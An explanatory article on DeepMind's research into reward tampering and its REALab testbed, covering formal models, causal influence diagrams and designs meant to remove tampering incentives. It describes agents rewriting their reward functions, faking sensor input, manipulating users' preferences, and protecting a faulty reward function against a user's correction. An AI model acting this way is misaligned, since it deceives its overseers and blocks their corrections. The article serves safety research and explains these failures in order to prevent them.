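# DeepMind's research on reward tampering and the REALab platform, 2019 to 2021

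## What is reward tampering, and how did DeepMind come to study it?

Reward tampering occurs when a learning agent inappropriately influences its own reward process. That process consists of the program that computes the reward, the information the program takes in, and any human feedback used to train it. By tampering, an agent can get a high reward without doing the task its designers intended. Between 2019 and 2021, a small group at DeepMind, Google's London artificial intelligence laboratory, wrote three papers on the problem. One analyses when agents have an incentive to tamper. Another describes REALab, a simulated world in which agents can tamper, and a companion paper proposes decoupled approval, a training method that aims to remove the incentive. All three start from the observation that an agent's feedback is produced in the same world the agent acts in.

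### Reinforcement learning and the secure feedback assumption

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a chessboard or of the dirt and furniture around a robot vacuum cleaner. It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected total reward. A chess agent can therefore learn to win by being rewarded for wins, without anyone explaining how.

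The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a gridworld as its running example, a board of square cells where the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The agent's reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

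In the plain version of that game, the formula is outside the board, so the agent cannot push anything that would turn the minus sign into a plus. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call this the secure feedback assumption, under which the agent's actions cannot alter its feedback, so the reward it observes always matches the true reward. They think the assumption is reasonable for much of current practice, because simulators keep the reward channel separate from the simulated world, and robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically away from the machines that calculate its rewards.

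It looks much less safe when a person supplies the feedback. Kumar and colleagues describe an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's reports of satisfaction. The assistant can type, open applications and show the user things. Suppose it steers the user towards addictive games. Someone who depends on those games has preferences that are easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up, although the user might have objected to the plan beforehand. The ratings can still be honest, because the user has changed.

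Kumar and colleagues define the true reward in this example as the user's satisfaction according to their idealized preferences, before any manipulation. They count the gap between those preferences and the ones the user reports as corruption of the feedback. Their account depends heavily on this definition, but it isn't obvious how anyone would apply it to a real user, whose tastes shift for many reasons, often harmless ones. Kumar and colleagues admit that tampering is hard to define precisely, even when intuitions about a particular case are clear.

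The evidence they had in 2020 was also mixed. They cite experiments in which recommendation algorithms changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes, but note that most large studies of political polarization found fairly mild effects, in both directions. Their case rests more on the expectation that influenceable feedback will become normal in important applications, because people will supply much of the feedback and systems will get better at understanding and shaping their surroundings.

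### Tampering, gaming, hacking and wireheading

Researchers have used several related terms inconsistently, of which "reward hacking" is the broadest. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter apply it to any case where an agent seems to have found a better strategy but has really found a loophole. For example, a house robot is reward hacking if it stands in the shower because the water short-circuits its reward sensor.

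Reward gaming means earning unintended reward from a badly specified reward function while leaving the reward process intact. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) illustrated it with a small boat race in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The designers want the boat to complete laps, and it earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. An agent can collect just as many points by stepping back and forth over one tile, because the scoring program, though it runs as written, doesn't require laps.

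Tampering is a different problem because it can happen even if the scoring rules are faultless. For example, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use it to redefine the score.

Wireheading is an older term than reward tampering, and it recalls 1950s experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing a button to stimulate it, forgetting to eat and sleep. Writers on AI often use the word for an agent's seizing of its reward signal. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues treat this as one form of tampering with the reward function.

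Kumar and colleagues distinguish gaming from tampering by whether the feedback is inaccurate or insecure. Feedback is inaccurate if the designers' specification misses what they want, and insecure if the agent can alter it before receiving it. One of their hypothetical cases is an AI that manages an economy and is rewarded based on a combination of unemployment, inflation, GDP and other indicators. If the AI sacrifices something important that the list omits, it is gaming the reward. If it influences how surveys work so that reported unemployment falls while real unemployment doesn't, it is tampering. A better list of indicators would help prevent the gaming but not the tampering.

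The distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering is not always clear. In another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent waters tomatoes and earns reward for every plant that looks watered. It can also put a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered. Leike and colleagues classify this as reward gaming. Under the 2021 definitions it is RF-input tampering, which is tampering with the information the reward function (RF) receives about the world. The 2021 paper is itself inconsistent on this point, since its introduction excludes gaming from reward tampering and a later passage describes RF-input tampering as a kind of gaming.

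### Agents inside their world

The background to this research is embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

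Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. If AIXI's programmers press a button to reward it whenever it does something they like, it can get reward by working out what they like, but taking control of the button works better. The programmers might respond by building the button into the agent as a sealed box that punishes attempts to open it. An agent that understands its situation would still gain by taking over the box.

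Demski and Garrabrant say an agent gains nothing by hacking the box if it uses the current box to score the expected outcomes of its plans, because a plan to hack the box then scores poorly. They credit this idea to Daniel Dewey, and the DeepMind group developed a version of it. The idea doesn't solve the whole problem. Demski and Garrabrant write that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked," and an agent that has to learn what people value might still do well by changing the people, for instance with a drug that makes them care only about the drug.

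This bears on a common reply to stories about misbehaving agents, that the agent maximized its given reward function and the fault lies with whoever wrote it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, introducing their work on the discussion forum LessWrong, said that this reply typically assumes the wrong framing. The reply makes sense for Alexei, but for Emmy, "its reward function" could mean the function the designers intended, the program they installed, or that program as the agent has since altered it. An agent that rewrites its Super Mario score has maximized the number it receives, but to maximize the function its designers gave it, it would have had to keep playing.

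The reply holds if the reward function is defined as whatever number the agent receives in each state of the world, including tampered states, because the agent does maximize that function. This definition is mathematically valid, but no designer wrote that function, and specifying the original more carefully would not by itself remove the tampered states with high scores. The designer also has to consider other factors, such as what kind of feedback the agent receives and how training uses it.

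DeepMind's group studied only this part of embedded agency. Researchers including Hutter are still developing the wider theory. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails as an embedded agent in the ways people commonly claim.

### The corrupted reward channel

This research began before the group distinguished tampering from gaming. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between the Australian National University and DeepMind, added a corruption function to the MDP. For each state, this function turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. In the example of the robot in the shower, it maps every true reward to 1, the maximum. In an uncorrupted state, the observed reward equals the true reward. In the paper, "corruption"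 covers both the boat race and the hijacked reward channel.

They first prove that if there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted, no agent can reliably learn to do well. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the environment. Every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

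The proof starts with any environment whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and constructs its mirror image, where a state worth r is worth 1 − r. The mirror's corruption function is chosen to undo the flip, so the agent observes the same rewards in both environments and must behave the same way in both. If it collects true reward G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy could collect in the original, the agent's regret there is M − G. In the mirror, the best possible total is t − m, so the agent's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. Picking the environment where M − m is largest gives the theorem.

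This means that the high reward the robot gets in the shower may be faulty, but if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes may be the faulty one and the shower's reward may be accurate. The robot cannot tell which is true from anything it observes.

Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, since arbitrary corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. A second theorem seems more damaging. The researchers assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful. Even so, in some environments an agent does almost as badly as possible, with an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not guaranteed to be safe. This holds even for a Bayesian agent that aims at the true reward and treats the observed reward merely as evidence about it, because the agent still lacks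 the data it needs.

Their main solution is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for example from a story or a careful human evaluation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns what standing in the shower is worth only by standing there, so if that state is corrupt and gives a falsely high reward, no other observation contradicts it. With two states, each worth 0 or 1 and at most one of them corrupt, an agent with decoupled feedback might be told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Those values must be correct, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent with the same readings learns about each state only from that state, so it can rule out only one of the four possible combinations of values.

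If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, most of the observations must be correct, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

The guarantee requires that corruption depend on where the agent is when the feedback arrives, as it does with faulty sensors. Everitt and colleagues concede that a supervisor who makes systematic misjudgements probably requires different assumptions. The personal assistant also looks like a hard case, because a user whose tastes have changed keeps the new tastes in every later situation. In the theorem, q is then very large, and the majority may be wrong.

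### From the gridworlds to three papers

Everitt, Krakovna, Orseau and Legg, who had all worked on the corrupted reward paper, also worked on *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which came out in November 2017. Each of its environments has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers actually want. One environment directly challenges the dualistic assumption, because an action in the world can change the agent itself. The agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points on its way to gold worth 50, but the whisky raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random.

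Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps on each environment. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden function where it differed from the visible one. Leike and colleagues expected this, and they grant that such tests can seem unfair to an agent that never observes the function it is judged by. Kumar and colleagues later made the related criticism that if the environment fixes the reward the agent trains on, it is unclear how the agent should learn to maximize some other function. In REALab, therefore, the agent's designer chooses the feedback, and the true reward is used only for evaluation. Researchers still use the gridworlds. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents them as text to language models, with no description of the objectives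 or the reward structure.

Everitt's doctoral thesis followed in 2018. Kumar and colleagues credit the thesis, along with work by Demski and Garrabrant, with explaining tampering as a result of learning from embedded feedback. It also contained an early form of current-RF optimization, which judges future outcomes by the current reward function. A report from the same year classified the sources of misalignment in reinforcement learning agents and suggested a remedy for each. It now carries a notice that the 2019 paper on reward tampering supersedes it.

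Everitt and Hutter posted the first version of that paper in August 2019. In it, they distinguished tampering from gaming, a distinction the REALab paper later adopted. They also used causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, outcomes and rewards, to find out which things an agent could benefit from influencing. Kumar, Uesato, Krakovna, Everitt and Richard Ngo then shared drafts of the REALab and decoupled approval papers on LessWrong and asked for comments. Both papers appeared on the preprint server arXiv in November 2020.

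Everitt and Hutter thoroughly rewrote the 2019 paper with two new co-authors, Kumar and Krakovna. The new version is dated 29 March 2021, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published the paper, *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, in November 2021. A citation to "the reward tampering paper" may mean either version, and the two use different terms. The blog post on the early version lists tampering with user feedback, observations and beliefs as problems in addition to tampering with the reward function (RF). The 2021 version has two headings, RF-input tampering and RF tampering, the second of which now includes tampering with the feedback that trains the reward function.

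The wording of the central question also changed, from whether an agent has an "incentive" to tamper to whether tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning an event that the agent can cause and that in turn raises its observed reward. The rewrite is also more explicit about what the designers want. In the earlier rocks-and-diamonds game, the starting values of the reward parameters stood in for what the user wanted. The rewrite gives the intended reward function its own variable, separate from the implemented function that the agent might alter.

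## When does an agent gain by tampering, and which designs remove the gain?

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when an agent can gain by tampering. They look for paths from the agent's actions to its reward that run through the reward process. Most of their designs remove such a path by changing what the agent maximizes. They prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences.

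### How to read a causal influence diagram

In the diagram, squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds the rewards it maximizes, and circles everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. For an ordinary MDP, arrows run from the first action A₁ to the next state S₂, and from S₂ to the reward R₂ and the following state S₃.

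Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal for an agent only if a chain of forward-pointing arrows runs from the agent's decision through that variable to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions, so the system may gain by making those opinions more predictable. If the reward came instead from a model of the user's original opinions, fixed in advance, the user's current opinions would no longer affect the reward, and the system would have no reason to manipulate them.

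Suppose the user sees the posts the system chose, but holds the opinions that some other posts would have produced. Under the formal definition, the system has an incentive to influence opinions if this would change the expected number of clicks under every optimal policy. For diagrams with a single decision, the paper proves that the path rule is exact. If no path runs through X, no system with that diagram has the incentive, and if a path does, at least one such system has it.

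A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one is present, because an arrow shows only that one variable may affect another. A particular user's opinions, for example, might not respond to posts at all. The analysis also covers only the incentives created by the objective an agent is given. Everitt and colleagues set aside the possibility that training produces a system with a different objective.

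Other researchers have since used the rule to check training methods. *MONA* (2025) proposes a method for preventing multi-step reward hacking, and uses the rule to prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to control the state immediately after its action, but no later states. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all of these states.

### Current-RF optimization

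To study RF tampering, Everitt and colleagues put the reward function on the rocks-and-diamonds board. The reward at each step is now

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each parameter is +1 or −1 and the agent can change it by walking to a particular tile. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, as in the original game. The implemented function starts out faulty, in favour of rocks, and the user can correct it later.

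A standard agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future time steps t, so the reward function in place at each step scores the state at that step. The diagram has a path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, from the agent's action, through the reward function, to the reward. The agent uses this path when it sets both parameters to +1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

Current-RF optimization changes one subscript in the agent's objective. At time k, the agent chooses its action to maximize the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every future state with the reward function in place at time k. The agent would still benefit if Θₖ gave higher rewards, but Θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts, and the diagram has no arrow from the action to Θₖ.

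To do this, the agent needs query access to the reward function, meaning it can compute a state's reward without visiting that state. This is feasible if the function is a computer program that accepts the agent's own representation of the world as input. The 2019 version of the paper traces the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it in 2007 for his "Gödel machines", theoretical agents that can rewrite any part of their own code. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) had drawn it as a diagram two months earlier.

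In their 2019 blog post, Everitt and colleagues tested current-RF optimization on a small scale. Their current-RF agent learned one value function for rocks in the goal area and another for diamonds, and used the current reward function to choose which one to maximize. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper and collected more reward, while the current-RF agent left the reward function alone and did much better at collecting diamonds. The result supports the argument in a case where the value function could be split in two, but Everitt and colleagues expected agents that learn without a model of the world to be harder to convert in general.

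### What should the agent assume about its future self?

A current-RF agent's objective can change over time, because it uses Θₖ at time k and Θₖ₊₁ at the next step, and the two may differ. It might carry rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, clear them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to deal with it.

A TI-considering agent takes the change in its reward function into account. It plans by backward induction, starting at the last step and working out what its later self would do under each possible reward function. It then picks the action with the best consequences according to its present function. This adds the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃. The new reward function would change what the agent does next, though not how the agent now scores S₃. On the board, the agent therefore protects its faulty reward function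 from the user and gathers rocks.

Preventing changes to the reward function would be useful if the function were correct, because the agent would also protect it against accidents and intruders. If the function is faulty, this is a serious problem, and under the 2021 definitions, preventing the user's updates is a form of reward tampering.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. It simulates each policy to the end, scores the results with Θₖ, and takes the first step of the best policy. The simulated future actions don't depend on Θ₂, so the agent can't improve its score by influencing Θ₂. It therefore has no reason to rewrite the reward function or resist a correction, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds.

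However, the agent doesn't help the user correct it. In an example from the 2019 version, an agent rewarded for diamonds can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if it knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will then change its reward function, it has no reason to hold back. The design can also fail by accident if the agent learns during training to predict accurately how its own objective will change. The 2019 version suggests that whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. SARSA, which learns the value of actions given how the agent actually behaves, may tend to produce TI-considering agents, while Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may tend to produce TI-ignoring ones.

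The argument for TI-ignoring agents also needs three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read it, changing it may pay. For example, a business partner might sign a contract only with an agent whose reward function makes it keep its promises.
- The reward function is uninformative about the world. If a future correction would also reveal something about the hidden state, the agent's later actions could make use of it, and the agent might then gain by influencing the correction to make it more informative.
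- The reward function is state-based, so it scores the world and not the reward function itself. A function that gave points for having generous parameters later would restore the incentive to change them.

Privacy seems particularly hard to guarantee if the "reward function" is a person's preferences, since preferences affect what people do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In one example, a recommender can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob initially values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each later one at +100. Exposing him yields a net gain from the third step onwards if each step is scored by his preferences at the time, but never if every step is scored by his initial preferences.

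Carroll and colleagues list the 2021 reward tampering paper among works that use something like this initial-preference objective, and they show that the objective can still go wrong. If Bob starts as a believer, the recommender keeps him one and pulls him back if he changes his mind. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy. It changes his preferences even though that isn't its objective, because the life he initially ranked highest is one that changes them.

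A TI-ignoring agent should do somewhat better here, because it checks the current reward function at every step. It would stop showing Bob conspiracy theories once he lost interest, and stop encouraging Derek once he was miserable. But it would still have persuaded Derek in the first place, and it would keep reinforcing Bob's beliefs for as long as he held them.

### Learning the intended reward function

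Both kinds of current-RF agent accept the implemented reward function as given until someone changes it. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that try to infer the intended function, Θ*, from the user's feedback. Such an agent could influence the feedback so that it "learns" an easier objective. Everitt and colleagues describe two designs that avoid this.

In direct learning, Θ* is a hidden fact about the user. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible intended functions, updates it by Bayes' rule on the states, user data and actions it observes, and scores states by their expected reward under the updated distribution. Its actions can change the data but not Θ*, so it gains nothing by forging a message from the user, provided it models forged messages as carrying no information about what the user intended.

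A direct learner has to consider, for each plan, what it would learn while carrying out that plan. If it instead scores all future plans with a best guess of Θ* formed from the data so far, it is another TI-ignoring agent.

The other design uses a counterfactual reward function. The designers specify a safe policy, which the agent need not follow. To evaluate a plan, the agent:

1. predicts the states and reward-function updates that the plan would lead to;
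2. infers from them what the intended function probably is;
3. works out which updates the user would have made if the agent had followed the safe policy instead;
4. scores the predicted states with those hypothetical reward functions.

Tampering changes the actual updates, but not the ones the user would have made under the safe policy.

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, a direct learner or a counterfactual agent can head for the diamonds before the user makes a correction, if it can predict that correction, whereas the TI-ignoring agent collects rocks until the correction arrives. But direct learners and counterfactual agents may also ignore a real correction. A direct learner with a wrong model of the user may treat the correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may disregard it because the user would not have made it under the safe policy, which could easily happen if the correction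 responds to something the safe policy would never do.

Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining these designs in an agent that learns the intended function but is TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace it with a process that always returns the current implemented function, and the agent has no incentive to prevent the replacement.

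### Tampering with what the reward function sees

None of these designs is enough if the agent can give the reward function false observations without changing the function itself. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only the four tiles above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit a special tile to add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

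This is RF-input tampering, which follows the path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂, where O₂ is the observation and Θᴼ₂ describes how the observation relates to the world. Current-RF optimization doesn't block this path, because the current reward function rewards fake diamonds as much as real ones. An agent that shares its camera with the reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, since it also needs to see where it is going. The agent loses that reason if the two have separate sensors.

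One remedy is a history-based reward function, which takes in every action and observation so far. This history shows which deterministic policy the agent has followed, so the function can give reward only for a good one. On the board, it would give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right, and stops. Such a function exists for any task that some deterministic policy reliably performs. This result is weak in practice because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, a designer who already knew the policy could simply program it. A useful function would have to reward success however the agent achieved it, which is much harder if the agent can alter the evidence. History-based rewards also don't prevent RF tampering, because the original function can't penalise the agent after being replaced.

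The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that predicts what it will see has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because it can later remove the pictures of diamonds from the lens and see the board again. A reward function that uses the agent's estimate of where the real diamonds are would not count the pictures.

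Rewarding an agent based on its beliefs works only if the reward function can interpret them, and their encoding may change. For example, if one predictive model represents 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and its successor represents it as (0.1, 0.9), a fixed reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour after the change. A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, while a TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence it if the reward function is fixed and the model is private. Beliefs also contain no information beyond the agent's history, so if its observations never reveal progress on the task, its beliefs won't either.

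### Where does the reward function end?

The diagrams have one node for the reward function and another for the rest of the state. In a real problem, it may be hard to tell whether an action changed the reward function or changed something else in the world that affects the reward. Current-RF optimization seems to require a sharp boundary between the two.

The gridworld in the 2019 blog post illustrates the difficulty. It borrows from *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can change some of the rules by pushing the words that state them. There are more rocks than diamonds, so the agent does best by first pushing the word "reward" to make rocks count. Everitt and colleagues describe this as tampering, since the user wanted diamonds. However, someone who knows *Baba Is You* could reasonably consider it legitimate play, because changing the rules is a normal part of the game.

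One reply is that the labels are only for human analysts. The algorithm needs a function it can query, and it uses that function to score predicted states however people label the parts of the board. I think this is right for a reward function that exists as a separate program.

In the gridworld, though, the designers have to separate the reward function from the rest of the environment themselves, by telling the agent which tiles describe it. If the reward comes from people's reactions, there may be no separate program for the agent to query.

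The 2021 paper defines tampering in a way that doesn't depend on where the reward function is located. It assumes that the user relies on certain "intended-RF conditions", under which they hope the implemented function will come to match the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail. This explains the disagreement over *Baba Is You* quite well, since pushing the word is tampering rather than ordinary play only if the user was relying on it to stay put.

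The definition is less helpful to someone building an agent. The conditions may be implicit, and the paper's typical examples are that the agent does not tamper with the source code or the feedback, which uses the word being defined. The definition bases the boundary on the user's expectations rather than on the machine, which is arguably right, but someone still has to find out what those expectations are.

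Even with an agreed boundary, the path rule can be too coarse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a person who can override an AI system based on what they observe of its conduct. The system can influence those observations honestly, by behaving well, or by manipulating them directly. The rule flags both routes because they pass through the same node. The paper separates them by checking whether the system would still gain from influencing the observations if the route through its actual conduct were cut.

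### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) builds this kind of cut into the agent's objective. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is both hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part. Designers calculate it by replacing the delicate variables with the values they would have had under some default behaviour.

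The simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent does this to get the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates its plans as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the objective removes its incentive to move the person but still lets it respond when the path is clear.

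Several earlier designs fit this pattern. Current-RF optimization treats the reward function as delicate and holds it at its present value. The counterfactual reward function design holds the reward function at the values it would have had under the safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues also count decoupled approval among these designs. *Human Control* (2023) adds causal indifference, a proposal for agents that prepare for a shutdown instruction but disregard their own influence on whether it comes.

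These designs also share a weakness, since the designers still have to decide which variables are delicate and draw the causal graph. Farquhar and colleagues admit that in real settings it is "unclear how to carve up reality". A simulator can calculate the effects, but experiments generally can't measure them over more than one time step.

Removing the incentive is also not enough if the delicate part changes easily by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article, treating the users' preferences as delicate. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and they did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. Even a system that recommended articles at random caused some drift, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

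## How does REALab simulate tampering, and does it match what later systems do?

A causal influence diagram can show that an agent has no incentive to tamper, but it can't show what a trained agent will do. REALab is a simulated 3D world for testing this. Its agents learn from feedback stored in the positions of physical objects, which they can push, carry or throw. Kumar and colleagues developed it alongside a formal model of the same situation.

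### Corrupt feedback MDPs

The formal model is the corrupt feedback MDP, or CFMDP. It extends the corrupted reward model of 2017 to any kind of feedback, including demonstrations and ratings of proposed actions. A CFMDP contains an ordinary MDP with a true reward function r, a set of queries the agent can send, a set of possible feedback values, and a corruption function c. Each time step t goes as follows:

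1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and sends a query Kₜ, which may concern that action or a different one.
2. The supervisor's true feedback is Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ), where δ is the feedback function.
3. The world moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁) and never sees Dₜ₊₁ itself.

Tampering is possible because c depends on the new state, which the agent's action helped cause. In the personal assistant example, the true feedback for opening an addictive game might be 2 out of 10, but the user, now absorbed in the game, reports 9. A learning algorithm that treats the 9 as the true feedback will train the agent to open the game more often.

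The agent designer chooses the feedback function δ, so it is not part of the CFMDP. A separate environment designer sets the task and the true reward. The agent designer knows the true reward function and can use a copy of it as feedback, but the copy's output still passes through an environment that the agent can alter. If the observed reward were also the final score, an agent that tampered successfully would be counted as having done the task well.

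The formal model requires someone to choose a realistic corruption function, which is difficult. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who reads inaccurate news. This may badly corrupt the supervisor's approval of the agent's actions, but it has little effect on feedback based on the supervisor's bank balance. A single function can cover both cases in principle, but the states of a CFMDP have no internal structure to derive it from. In REALab, the corruption function follows from the simulated physics.

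### Registers, meters and feedback providers

REALab's tasks run on the Unity game engine. The agent controls an avatar, sees through its eyes, and looks for apples among walls, buttons and gates. There is no reward channel, so the agent designer has to build one from three kinds of component:

- A register is a physical object that stores a value, for example in its position.
- A meter measures something about the simulation, such as the number of apples collected so far, and writes it to a special register that the agent can't read.
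- A feedback provider stands in for the supervisor. It receives the agent's view and the register readings, works out the feedback, and writes it to a register for the agent to read.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, the feedback provider reads the score from a meter, subtracts the previous score, and writes the difference as the reward. If the agent moves the meter's register, it gives the reward function false information, which is RF-input tampering. If the agent moves the feedback register, it changes the reward after the function has computed it. Kumar and colleagues argue that this can also represent tampering with the function itself, since the agent learns from the same numbers either way.

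The main type of register consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the distance from the first to the second along one axis. With the base block at 0 and the offset block at 3, the register stores 3. If the agent pushes the offset block to 8, the next reading is 8. The feedback provider's next write moves the block back to its correct position, so only one reading is corrupt.

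Moving the base block has a lasting effect because the agent reads values relative to the block's current position, while the feedback provider writes them relative to its original position. Suppose the agent moves the base block from 0 to −5. To store 3, the feedback provider puts the offset block at 3, and the agent reads 3 − (−5) = 8. If the next value is −1, the agent reads 4. Every reading is 5 too high as long as the base block stays at −5.

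Kumar and colleagues wanted registers to model both momentary distortions of a user's reports and lasting changes in the user's preferences. The model of lasting changes is crude because a two-block register can't represent a permanent change that affects only particular actions. Adding 5 to every reading is like making the user more generous about everything, whereas a user hooked on games rates games higher and perhaps other activities lower.

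### Telling tampering from accident

Kumar and colleagues evaluate agents by their true return (the total true reward) and by corruption (the difference between the value written to a register and the value later read from it). In the first experiments, reported in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counted an episode as tampering if this difference exceeded 10 at any point. This cut-off excludes small errors from the physics simulation, but it would also exclude the shift of 5 in the example above, which is five times the value of a small apple in their main task.

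Neither measure identifies the cause of the corruption. An agent with no incentive to tamper may knock over a register while exploring at random, or something else in the environment may disturb it. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to separate active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback mechanism working. They therefore recommend comparing an agent's corruption and performance with a baseline agent's, and they count a design as tampering if it produces more corruption than the baseline.

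An agent can also behave well by accident. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* describes a model that was tested in the language-model version of the gridworlds. It scored very well on a test of whether agents resist being switched off, but its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. REALab agents produce no written reasoning, so researchers can judge them only by their behaviour.

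### Is REALab a good test?

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete" unit test, a programmers' term for a small automatic check on one part of a system. They would be extremely wary of using a design in the real world if it tampered in REALab, but a design that doesn't tamper there might still do so elsewhere.

The "incomplete" half of the claim is well supported. There are far fewer ways to corrupt a pair of blocks than to mislead a person, so a program that detects tampering has an easier job in REALab. Designers can also put registers out of the way, while a personal assistant has to deal with its supervisor constantly. The platform has other limits as well:

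- Agents can solve the existing tasks without noticing the registers. When the registers were too far from the apples, agents didn't explore enough to discover tampering, so the researchers had to adjust the distance.
- A two-block register holds one number. Current-RF optimization needs access to a whole reward function, which is too much information for it.
- Agents can't alter their own source code or the internal activity of their neural networks.

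The same agent design might tamper with the registers in one layout and ignore them in another. A low tampering rate is therefore weak evidence that the design avoids tampering, unless some other agent has tampered in the same layout.

The "valid" half rests on Kumar and colleagues' judgement, which they admit is subjective, that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world. This seems right for feedback the agent can reach. But an ordinary reinforcement learner that moves registers in REALab may be safe in a factory where the reward computer is in another building. Failure in REALab is therefore evidence about the incentives a design gives the agent, but the danger also depends on how secure the feedback is where the agent is used. An agent can also do badly for reasons unrelated to tampering. Uesato and colleagues found that agents trained to imitate a demonstrator performed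 much worse when they had to read the demonstrations from registers, and attributed this largely to the way the registers worked.

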